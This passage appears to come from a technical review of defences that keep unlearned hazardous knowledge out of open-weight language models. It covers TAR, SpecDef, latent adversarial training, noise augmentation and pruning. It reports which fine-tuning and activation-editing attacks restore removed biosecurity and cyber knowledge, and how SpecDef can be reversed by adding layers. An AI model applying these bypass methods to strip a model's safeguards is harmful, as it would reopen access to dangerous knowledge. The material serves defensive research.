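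Those scores are all multiple-choice. The only conversation test is on a separate TAR model, trained to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Its MT-Bench score fell considerably, from 8.1 to 6.3. Before any tampering, it also complied with 31% of jailbreak prompts, against 15% for the original model. The gain in robustness was small, with TAR complying with 64% after fine-tuning and the original with 73%.

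### The attacks that still succeed

Biosecurity accuracy averaged 35.2% across the 26 attacks, but the results fell into two groups. Eighteen attacks left accuracy between 24% and 30%, close to guessing, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. The most effective attack recovered about 94% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, and an attacker who can try several attacks will keep the best one.

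The simulated attacks all used the same optimiser, updated every weight and lasted 64 steps. TAR held up well against attacks of the same kind that ran for 500 steps, but less well against different kinds. The eight successful attacks used a different optimiser, a slower or cyclical learning rate, or a small trainable adapter in place of full fine-tuning. In chemical security and cybersecurity, the best attacks reached only 38% and 36% accuracy, recovering a little over half of the original model's margin above chance.

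Tamirisa and colleagues showed that they could patch a known weakness. In an earlier version, a family of attacks that mixes retain and forget text brought accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a short form of this attack to the simulated attacks, the same family reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. However, developers can patch only against attacks they have thought of, and they can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

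TAR models can still learn harmless material. After fine-tuning on economics text, the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But this test used a learning rate one-tenth of the lower rate in the standard attacks. At that rate, fine-tuning on forget text brought WMDP-Bio accuracy back to about 60%, so the economics result comes from a setting where TAR resisted attacks poorly.

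At higher rates the side effects may be worse. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps the removed knowledge suppressed after an attack, the attacked model also scores poorly on MMLU. TAR apparently prevents recovery of the knowledge partly by letting the fine-tuned model lose general capability. That is fine when the person fine-tuning is an attacker, but Tamirisa and colleagues warn that an ordinary user whose data happens to contain some forget text could also end up with a poor model.

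### Compute per outer step

A direct implementation would simulate 64 separate attacks of increasing length for every update, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 gradients. TAR instead runs one 64-step attack and treats each point along it as an attack of that length. If it measures the tamper-resistance loss at every fourth point, as the paper suggests, one outer step needs:

- 64 gradients for the simulated attack
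- 16 gradients for the tamper-resistance loss
- 1 gradient for the retain loss

That makes 81 gradients per outer step and about 61,000 over the 750 steps, not counting Random Mapping. By the same method of counting, TAR takes roughly 160 times as many gradients as NPO with SAM, though the ratio is approximate because batch sizes differ.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs but don't give a running time, so the number of GPU hours is unknown. They list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation. Shortening the simulated attack would save compute but reduce robustness. They tested inner loops, which simulate the attack, of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the attacker's error stayed high for longer with longer loops.

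### What later tests found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the first release of TAR was claimed to resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They reran three of its 1,000-step attacks with the official code and five random seeds each. Changing only the seed, which reorders the attacker's training examples, made some attacks succeed.

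Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software library default that had overridden their random seeds. As a result, the test attacks had used the same example orders as TAR's training. After they fixed this, the attacker's error stays high for about 500 steps, then varies from run to run. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

The random seed affects results for other defences as well, so a single run can make a defence look much stronger than several runs would. RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards noise, let through 16%, 44% and 37% of harmful requests in three runs of one attack by Nguyen and colleagues.

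Outside tests have also searched harder for effective attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 configurations of each attack on each of 21 models, including the TAR model trained for refusals. It kept only attacks that lowered a model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than a tenth, so breaking the model did not count as a success. For every model, at least one of these attacks raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper did not test TAR's unlearning models, so its results provide little direct evidence about them.

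The most relevant test for unlearning is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which attacked ten earlier defences at several learning rates and counted the steps until WMDP-Bio accuracy passed 60%. Every defence failed at one or more learning rates. The table shows some of the defences, with the fewest steps needed at any learning rate, averaged over three seeds. ELM is another unlearning method, and the last row is a model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained on data with dangerous text filtered out.

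| Defence | Fewest steps to 60% on WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| ELM | 20 |
| RMU | 23 |
| NPO | 40 |
| NPO + SAM | 43 |
| GradDiff | 50 |
| TAR | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 126 |

TAR at least delayed the attacker more than any other method applied after training. At the slowest learning rate it held accuracy to 31% for 510 steps, so a test at a single learning rate can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The 60% target complicates the comparison a little because the undefended Llama scored only 48% in this set-up. The attacks were therefore teaching the model new answers as well as bringing back old ones.

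An attacker who searches over learning rates needs about 56 more steps against TAR than against an undefended model, and only 23 more than against NPO with SAM. The developer computes tens of thousands of extra gradients to impose that delay.

### Making fine-tuning slow: SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues start from the theory of how fast training can converge, which depends on L, the maximum curvature of the attacker's loss. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is small compared with 1/L. Even for the best method that uses only gradients, the number of steps needed to guarantee convergence is proportional to the square root of L, so raising L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies that number by 100.

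They considered other ways to slow an attacker. Places where training gets stuck at a high loss are rare and hard to find. Moving the model far from the attacker's goal is also difficult, because a pretrained model starts close to a good solution for most tasks. Flattening the loss, as SAM does, lets the attacker take larger steps to compensate. The remaining option was to increase the curvature of the loss.

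Their method, SpecDef, does this by changing the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that the steepest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a weight matrix times factors that depend on the rest of the network. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by a factor α, then inserts a new layer after each of the five to cancel the change exactly.

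For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef would make it multiply by 20,000 and then by 0.0001. The output is the same, but increasing the second number by only 0.0001 now doubles the output. Any learning rate large enough to teach the model something therefore destabilizes training.

The experiments applied SpecDef to a Llama model already unlearned with ELM. With α at 10,000, the relearning attack ruined the model within ten steps at every learning rate and seed tested, which the paper counts as a successful defence. The ruined models scored between 17% and 20% on WMDP-Bio.

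SpecDef leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged, so it adds almost no capability loss beyond that of the base unlearning method. Even with α set to one billion, no benchmark score fell by more than a point, and MMLU did not fall at all. The method requires no training, and modifying ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. The inserted layers make the model somewhat larger at inference. Modifying every layer of a small model increased it from 360 million to 876 million parameters.

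SpecDef's main drawback is that it blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which affects everyone who wants to adapt the model. This is a serious loss for many users of open models, and MMLU doesn't measure it. Rosati and colleagues hope future versions could restrict the slowdown to particular kinds of data.

### The limit on slowing an attacker

The same paper proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of defence. Under standard assumptions about the network, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. If the largest singular value after the defence is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding layers that make the model at most about k times as large. For example, if M is a million, the attacker can reduce it to 1,000 by about doubling the model's size, or to 100 by about tripling it.

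This arithmetic favours the attacker, because the defender has to square M to double k, and computers can only represent numbers up to a certain size and precision. In a test on the 360-million-parameter model, with SpecDef applied to all layers, undoing the defence required a model about 4 times larger at α = 100,000, 6 times at 1 million and 10 times at 10 million. In the one case that was timed, memory use rose from 1.6 GB to 9.3 GB and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

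A cheap consumer graphics card can handle 9.3 GB, so this barely slows down anyone attacking a small model. Tenfold growth is a much bigger obstacle to attacking a model that already fills a server. But Rosati and colleagues did not try to disguise the inserted layers, and an attacker who recognises them could probably remove the defence with far fewer resources than the theorem predicts.

The theorem covers defences that work by slowing training. It does not rule out a defence in which the model truly lacks the knowledge, although the filtered model's results in the table above suggest that an attacker with the right text can teach such a model fairly quickly too.

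### Is a delay worth paying for?

The value of these defences depends partly on who is fine-tuning the model. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody intends harm, from security, where somebody does. A user who fine-tunes a model for customer service might remove a safeguard without knowing it, and a defence that delays removal even modestly prevents that. A delay also deters people with little skill or money. Qi and colleagues compare such a guarantee to the ratings for household safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe resists an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes, which is still useful to a buyer if the rating is accurate.

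Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers may be liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, and that a safeguard anybody can remove in a few minutes may not count as a reasonable precaution.

An open model cannot be recalled. How hard the attack is for an average attacker matters only until one capable attacker breaks the defence and shares the resulting model, which everyone else can then download. For biological weapons, the worst-case attacker matters most, and Rosati and colleagues accept that their defence would not stop a state. Qi and colleagues worry that published robustness claims create a false sense of security, which then influences decisions about release.

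TAR's main biosecurity model permanently loses 30% of its above-chance MMLU accuracy, for every user, to make the best attack in the sweep 56 steps longer. That loss is hard to justify against a determined attacker, and SAM on a base method such as GradDiff provides much of the same delay with a fraction of the compute. SpecDef is a reasonable choice for a developer who is worried about accidents and doesn't mind blocking all fine-tuning. Neither TAR nor SpecDef should count for much in deciding whether dangerous knowledge is safe to release.

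*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because attackers who run a model on their own machines can instead manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. TAR simulates only attacks that change the weights, while latent adversarial training simulates changes to the activations.

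## Training against changes to activations

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) attacked a Zephyr-7B model after RMU had lowered its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.5% to 28.0%. Cancelling one direction in each layer's activations restored accuracy to 64.0% without any fine-tuning. The attack requires access to the original model, which a developer who releases only the unlearned version can withhold.

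### The search and the update

Latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares a model for this kind of change. "Latent" here means internal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two pieces, early layers that turn text into activations and later layers that turn activations into predictions. Between the two, LAT adds a change δ to the activations. For unlearning, each training step works as follows:

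1. With the weights fixed, LAT searches for the δ that makes the model best at predicting a piece of forget text. It moves δ along the gradient several times, and shrinks it back whenever its length exceeds a limit ε.
2. With that δ in place, it updates the weights to lower the forget loss.
3. It computes the retain loss without δ, so the model also practises working normally.

The objective, minimised over the weights θ, is:

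forget loss(θ, with δ\* added to the activations) + λ × retain loss(θ)

where δ\* is the change of length ε or less that best restores the forget text.

SAM follows the same procedure as LAT, but it shifts the weights instead of the activations, finds the shift in one step, and applies it to a whole batch, whereas LAT finds a separate δ for each example. LAT can also use different losses to find δ and to update the weights. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU, they chose δ to minimise the model's prediction error on forget text, while the weight update still pushed the activations towards RMU's random direction.

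This version is called targeted LAT because it searches for changes that cause a specific unwanted behaviour. Untargeted LAT only looks for a change that spoils the wanted behaviour. In a test on refusing harmful requests, the untargeted version reduced general performance less but was much less robust to two of the six attacks.

LAT is awkward to tune. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of data, layers and ε all mattered, and they had to interleave ordinary fine-tuning batches to keep training stable. With RMU, δ worked best in the layer just before the one where RMU measures its loss. When they applied δ one layer earlier, they had to use a smaller ε, or δ prevented RMU from unlearning at all.

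### Passes and capability

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment on refusals, LAT took nine times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary refusal training, which would fit eight search steps and one update for each batch. R2D2, a rival method that searches for attack prompts during training, took 6,558 times as many as ordinary refusal training.

They give no such ratio for unlearning, but it can be estimated. If RMU with LAT also uses eight search steps, each training step needs ten gradients: eight for the search, one for the forget loss and one for the retain loss. RMU alone needs two, which gives a ratio of five. The real ratio is probably higher, because RMU can stop at layer 7, where it measures its loss, while the search has to run all 32 layers to get a prediction. LAT therefore needs several times the compute of SAM but far less than TAR. All the LAT runs finished within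 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU.

The table shows what LAT did to general capability. AGIEval is a benchmark made from human exam questions.

| Task and model | Test | Original | Without LAT | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 46.7% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| Forgetting biology and cybersecurity with RMU, Zephyr-7B | AGIEval | 39.5% | 35.8% | 33.7% |
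| The same with gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B | AGIEval | 39.5% | 30.2% | 32.1% |

On MMLU, RMU with LAT scored 1.2 points below RMU alone, a small loss equal to about 3% of the original model's above-chance accuracy. LAT lowered the score more on AGIEval, where RMU alone lost 3.7 points and adding LAT increased that loss by more than half.

The Harry Potter experiment shows a clearer tradeoff. After correcting for chance, the model kept 95% of its MMLU score without LAT and 87% with it. But LAT made the model reveal less about the books. A language model scored how much each continuation revealed, and when the prompt included a summary of the series, LAT lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.039. Sheshadri and colleagues write that LAT dominates the alternatives on every measure except MMLU, the experiment's only measure of general capability, so both models belong on the tradeoff frontier.

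One variant trained small adapters and limited δ according to how much the activations normally vary in each direction. This removed the capability loss but also most of the benefit. MMLU was slightly higher with LAT than without (44.0% against 43.2%), but the score with the summary improved only from 0.130 to 0.119.

Gradient ascent is the exception in the table. Adding LAT raised its AGIEval score by about two points and lowered its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 37.4% to 26.9%, probably because gradient ascent alone was a poor base. It had lost over nine points of AGIEval without reducing biology accuracy to chance.

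### Rerouting and noising

Representation rerouting and representation noising (RepNoise) also change the activations for forget text, but without an inner search. Rerouting trains those activations to point in a direction unrelated to their original one, and trains the activations for retain text to stay the same. Unlike RMU, which moves the activations for all forget text towards one fixed random target, rerouting doesn't specify what the new direction should be. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, so that later fine-tuning has little useful structure to recover.

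*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on tinyMMLU, a cut-down version of MMLU. The rerouted model scored close to its base model, while RepNoise and RMU with LAT both scored lower. Because tinyMMLU is so small, it shows the direction of a loss more reliably than its size. Still, the result for RMU with LAT suggests that the 1.2-point loss Sheshadri and colleagues measured may not hold for every training run.

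All of these models resisted reworded prompts, including those with Hindi filler text in front, which had recovered much of the knowledge from ELM. Jang and colleagues suspect that RepNoise and RMU with LAT resisted partly because they had become less capable overall. Rerouting resisted the prompts and kept its capability. But rewording a prompt is a much weaker test than editing activations directly. RMU passed the same prompt tests, yet in Dang and colleagues' experiment, cancelling a few directions in its activations undid nearly all its forgetting.

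### Harmless questions that contain a forget-set word

Unlearning can also make a model fragile when nobody is attacking it. Dang and colleagues define retain-robustness as an unlearned model's ability to keep its general knowledge when a harmless question happens to contain words from the forget set.

To test it, they replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in the WMDP forget set. This makes the questions slightly easier for an undamaged model, because the new option is usually absurd. The original Zephyr-7B's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 59.8%.

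The unlearned models got much worse. Dang and colleagues tested nine methods. Three were RMU and two close variants, and the other six paired each of three output-based methods with each of two retain losses. Both losses keep the model's outputs on retain text close to the original model's. KL compares whole probability distributions, and MSE uses squared differences of log-probabilities. DPO, one of the output-based methods, trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forget-set answer. The table shows four of the nine methods, with the results after the repair explained in the next part.

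| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the word | WMDP, repaired | MMLU, repaired | MMLU with the word, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 29.8% | 56.9% | 52.3% |
| NPO, KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 27.7% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| NPO, MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% | 28.8% | 56.7% | 46.3% |
| DPO, MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

NPO with the KL retain loss kept 92% of the original model's above-chance accuracy on ordinary MMLU, but only 13% when the wrong answers included one virus name. All nine methods scored 11 to 35 points below the original model on the altered questions, and testing only on ordinary MMLU would have missed nearly all of this loss. The RMU family generally lost less accuracy than the others.

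Dang and colleagues compared two-word phrases from the forget set and found that the phrases most typical of their source document lowered accuracy most. The loss should therefore mainly affect people who ask about subjects close to the forgotten ones. Consistent with this, Llama-3-8B scored 60.3% on MMLU overall after RMU but 34.7% on its college biology questions.

### Why the words become triggers

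Dang and colleagues explain this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a trigger phrase makes the model produce a chosen output. In RMU, the forget set unintentionally acts as the poisoned data. The model learns to send the activations for forget-set words to a random vector wherever those words appear. The encyclopaedia text in the retain set probably contains too few of these words to teach the model an exception.

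This account predicts that a longer random vector makes the trigger stronger. RMU sets the vector's length with a parameter, c, and when Dang and colleagues raised c, accuracy on the altered questions fell, as predicted. Developers usually choose c to get the best forgetting, which may also strengthen the trigger.

The extension to NPO and its relatives is less secure, because those methods never set a target for the activations. The argument starts from small random noise, with variance μ, in the activations for forget text. On average, this raises the model's loss by

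(μ / 2) × the trace of H

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations. The trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is positive if the loss curves upwards around that point, which Dang and colleagues assume. Scrambling activations therefore raises the loss, and NPO raises the loss too. But the formula doesn't show that raising the loss has to scramble activations, since a model could get worse at forget text in many other ways. The measured drops are better evidence than the theory here.

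### Repairing it with random noise

Ordinary retain training makes the unlearned model match a frozen copy of the original on retain text. The repair, random noise augmentation (RNA), adds a little Gaussian noise to one layer of the frozen copy, here layer 7, and trains the unlearned model to match the noisy copy. The aim is to make the model depend less on the exact value of its activations, so that a stray forget-set word disturbs it less.

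RNA barely affects general capability. Across the nine methods, it raised accuracy on the altered questions by about 13 points on average, while accuracy on ordinary MMLU changed by between −0.5 and +0.8 points. On eight further tests, most changes were under a point. The main exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Accuracy on that test fell by 1 to 2.6 points for five of the six methods that work on outputs.

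RNA weakens the forgetting slightly. WMDP accuracy rose for all nine methods on Zephyr, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and by as much as 5.3 points on Llama-3-8B. The tradeoff seems reasonable, because adding RNA to RMU on the same Llama model raised college biology accuracy from 34.7% to 60.4%, while WMDP accuracy rose from 31.4% to 34.6%.

RNA needs no extra forward or backward passes, so a single run takes no more compute than the base method. Finding a good noise level, however, takes many runs. Dang and colleagues tried 10 levels for the RMU family and 14 for the others, with a full unlearning run for each, and reported the best. Too little noise had no effect, too much lowered accuracy again, and the best level differed between methods. They acknowledge that this search would take a lot of compute for very large models. Reporting only the best run also slightly overstates how well the method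 works.

Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. They set out to show that an RNA model very probably cancels the effect of a forget-set word. The formula they derive for that probability is:

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + r) )

Here η is the variance of the disturbance from the word, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r measures how much more sensitive the model becomes when the word is present. With η = ν and r = 1, the probability is about 35%. The probability never exceeds 50%, however large ν gets, so the argument for RNA is almost entirely experimental.

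Regularisers that take less compute sometimes do as well as RNA. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, beat RNA on one of the nine methods (45.4% against 41.9% on the altered questions). Dropout, which randomly zeroes some activations, reached 58.7% on another, but that model still had 51.9% accuracy on WMDP, so it had hardly unlearned anything and its high score on the altered questions means little.

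RNA can fail the same way when the base unlearning is badly tuned. On MUSE News, one RMU setting cut the retained-knowledge score from 64.2 to 18.0. Adding RNA at the highest noise level raised it to 51.0 but mostly undid the unlearning, as the score for knowledge of the forget set rose from 13.7 to 53.9.

### Does the robustness carry over to weight changes?

LAT made unlearned models somewhat more resistant to relearning. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned Zephyr model on a single batch of two examples from the forget set, repeated for up to 20 steps, and recorded the highest accuracy it reached. On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the accuracy gap to the original model when unlearning was done without LAT and 59.9% when it was done with LAT.

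The scores behind those averages make the benefit look smaller. In cybersecurity, the attack raised RMU alone from 28.4% to 35.0% and RMU with LAT from 24.4% to 31.0%, so both regained 6.6 points. The LAT model closed a smaller share of its gap only because it started lower. In biology, RMU alone ended at 50.3% and RMU with LAT at 43.0%, but the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points over three runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The gradient ascent result in biology is more convincing, since the plain version returned to the original model's accuracy and the LAT version stopped at 55.4%, seven points short.

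A lower end point still helps, because the attacker recovers less. But LAT seems to deepen the initial forgetting much more than it slows relearning. The attack budget was also tiny, and TAR's results show that outcomes can change a lot when an attacker has hundreds of steps and a choice of learning rates.

RepNoise was meant to resist fine-tuning from the start, but its protection varied widely between Nguyen and colleagues' repeated runs of one attack.

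RNA seems to make unlearned models less robust to weight changes. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 forget examples, and the RNA models appeared to relearn faster than those without noise. The RNA models also generally recovered more WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, though they stayed well below the original model. RNA made some unlearning methods more robust to pruning, which deletes selected weights, and made others less robust.

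Dang and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens the loss around the retain activations, and that a flatter loss is easier for an attacker to optimize by gradient descent. They borrow this explanation from theory about much simpler models and don't test it directly. It seems to conflict with results for SAM, where a flatter loss slows relearning. The two can be reconciled because SAM flattens the forget loss with respect to the weights, while RNA smooths the model's behaviour on retain text. Smoothing one doesn't necessarily protect the other.

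Faster relearning matters much more for a model that anyone can download and fine-tune than for one that the developer hosts, where users see only the answers. Dang and colleagues had hosted models in mind, and RNA is well worth trying for these models because it benefits ordinary users whose questions happen to mention a virus.

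## How far the weights move, and which weights

Robustness may also depend on how far unlearning moves the weights and which weights it moves. Papers usually measure this distance, called the update size, by the L2 norm of the weight changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

A large update might resist relearning because a short fine-tuning run can move the weights only a limited distance. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, an early Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 has a length of about 0.35. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured an update size of 0.75 for NPO on Llama-3.2-1B, so an attacker could cover that distance in about three steps. Setting selected weights to zero instead gave an update size between 80 and 120, which would take hundreds of steps to cover. But the attacker doesn't have to return to the original weights.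 Any weights at which the model gives the removed answers are enough, and some of these may be much closer.

A large update can also destroy unrelated abilities, depending on its direction. Suppose unlearning changes one layer's weight matrix by ΔW. Split the layer's inputs on retain text into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Let v be the unit vector along one of these directions and s the average squared size of the inputs along it. The average squared change in the layer's output on retain text is then:

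sum over all directions of s × ‖ΔW v‖²

If retain text uses one direction in weight space 100 times as heavily as another, a change of the same length does 100 times as much damage along the first direction as along the second. Random noise spreads over every direction, so it always changes the weights along the heavily used ones.

### Distance in image classifiers

The main evidence that distance predicts robustness comes from small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have about 11 and 21 million weights, and the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. They unlearned particular training images, so they could retrain a network without those images as a clean reference. They chose unusual images because a retrained network classifies typical ones correctly anyway.

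On CIFAR-10, the retrained network got about half of the forget set right. Many unlearned networks also scored about 50%, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with no forget images, brought them back to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed near 50%. The networks that recovered had generally stayed close to the original in L2 distance, and the more distant ones resisted better. Whether accuracy collapses on the straight line between the original and unlearned weights was a less reliable predictor.

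Siddiqui and colleagues then built methods that deliberately move the weights away from the original model's. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The table compares both with SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on forget images away from the original's, and with plain retain-set fine-tuning under weight decay. The attack used only the retain set.

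| Dataset | Method | Test accuracy before attack | Forget-set accuracy before attack | Forget-set accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay, 1 epoch | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay, 100 epochs | 88.2% | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight Distortion, 1 epoch | 84.5% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight Distortion, 100 epochs | 86.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% |
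| Imagenette | Retrained without the forget set | 87.3% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| Imagenette | SCRUB | 85.8% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Imagenette | Weight Distortion | 83.2% | 74.0% | 78.9% |
| Imagenette | Weight Dist Reg | 83.7% | 84.4% | 73.9% |

On Imagenette, the two distance methods scored about four points below the retrained network on test images. On CIFAR-10, Weight Distortion scored about eight points below a network that had barely changed. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across their methods, the ones that resisted relearning best had the lowest test accuracy. When they reused their settings on the larger ResNet-34, Weight Dist Reg lost its robustness, and its test accuracy was unusually high.

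Noise looks better on compute. A full 100-epoch unlearning run took about 2.5 hours, nearly as long as the original three-hour training, so a developer might as well retrain. But Weight Distortion, which adds noise to the weights, was already robust after one epoch. Adding noise to a language model before distillation applies the same idea at a much larger scale.

In language models, distance may also matter because quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, can restore unlearned knowledge, though it did not in these classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning moves each weight of a large model so little that rounding undoes the change.

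### Deep edits in small language models

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, found larger edits alongside greater robustness in language models. Their method, REPO, uses prompts that each have a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small classifier tries to tell from each token's activations which kind of continuation it belongs to, and the language model learns to defeat it. The objective is:

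α × retain loss − (1 − α) × classifier loss

The retain loss keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced the toxicity score on the toxic examples to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.153 for RMU. It also resisted relearning attacks with 10 forget examples or 1,000 retain examples better than the alternatives. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared activations before and after training, layer by layer, and found that REPO's changes reached deep into the network and were concentrated in the neurons most associated with toxic text. The edits became less precise when the classifier received averaged stretches of text instead of single tokens.

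A small change to a few weights can completely redirect an activation, so the distance activations move doesn't measure the size of the weight update. REPO therefore only loosely supports the idea that larger weight changes make unlearning more robust. Its edits also differed from those of the other methods in location as well as depth. The largest model tested had two billion weights. The utility scores came from WikiText, so they show little about the model's wider knowledge.

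### The forget-retain alignment gap

Chen and colleagues argue that update size is misleading because it ignores which weights moved. Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), gives every weight two importance scores. Let |W| be the weight's absolute value before unlearning, and let f and r be the size of the activations that reach it on forget text and retain text:

forget importance F = |W| × f / (r + ε)

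retain importance R = |W| × r / (f + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If D is the list of squared weight changes, the gap is:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − γ × cos(R, D)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers align, regardless of their overall size, and γ is 1 by default. In an example with two weights of size 1, the first receives activations of size 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second receives the reverse. Setting the first weight to zero gives a FRAG of about 0.94, and setting the second to zero gives −0.94. Spreading the same squared change equally over both gives 0. The update size is 1 in all three cases. The published scores reach 9.2, which this formula cannot produce with γ at 1, so Chen and colleagues must have rescaled them.

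FRAG should work because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation reaching it. Weights that are inactive on retain text therefore don't change when an attacker fine-tunes on that text. This argument is weaker if the attacker also has forget examples, which activate those weights again.

Chen and colleagues tested the two predictors on TOFU. They scored robustness by fine-tuning each model on forget and retain data together and recording how much its extraction strength rose. Extraction strength measures how readily a model reproduces the removed answers. They counted a model with collapsed utility as not robust, however little it relearned, because random damage also prevents recovery. When they included models ruined by noise, those models had the largest updates.

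Even among the healthy models, update size predicted robustness poorly. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1 with the rise in extraction strength. Over 30 models, the correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and only −0.36 for update size. Without the pruning method that Chen and colleagues designed around the same idea, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. With that method excluded, larger updates to the 3B model were associated with slightly weaker robustness.

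FRAG is much less useful for choosing between ordinary fine-tuning methods. On the 1B model, its average scores ranked NPO, gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU in the reverse order of their robustness, with RMU, the least robust, scoring highest. The good overall correlation must come largely from the difference between pruned and fine-tuned models, or between forget-set sizes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates pruned from fine-tuned models far better than it ranks fine-tuned models.

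### Pruning the weights that matter for the forget set

Their pruning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), ranks the weights in each row of a matrix and sets the top share to zero. The ranking is:

rank of F − β × rank of R + λ × rank of |W|

A higher β protects weights that are important for the retain set, and λ steers removal toward large weights so that it has a real effect. An earlier method, Selective Pruning, uses a similar comparison to remove whole neurons.

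In the table, utility is TOFU's combined score for the knowledge the model should keep, measured before the attacks. Extraction strength is measured after each of three kinds of attack and averaged, and lower is better.

| Model | Method | Update size | Utility | Extraction strength after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Never trained on the forget set | – | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Llama 1B | NPO | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
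| Llama 1B | Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Llama 1B | FRP, β = 0 | 111.5 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Llama 1B | FRP, β = 0.15 | 81.4 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3B | Never trained on the forget set | – | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3B | NPO | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3B | Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3B | FRP, β = 0.05 | 162.3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

On the 1B model, Selective Pruning moved the weights about 160 times as far as NPO and left the model with the same utility. FRP with β at 0.15 also matched NPO's utility and was clearly more robust.

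On the 3B model the advantage mostly disappears. NPO loses no utility, and FRP gives up about 0.1 of utility for a small gain in robustness. For this larger model, the results don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that FRP beats strong baselines at every matched level of utility.

FRP reduced capability more when unlearning cybersecurity knowledge in Qwen2.5-14B. It lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, keeping 78% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while RMU kept 99% and Selective Pruning 96%. After fine-tuning on retain data, FRP still held cybersecurity accuracy to 41.7%, against 55.2% for RMU and 58.3% for the original model. But the model kept half of its above-chance cybersecurity accuracy, and this is the attack FRP's design handles best.

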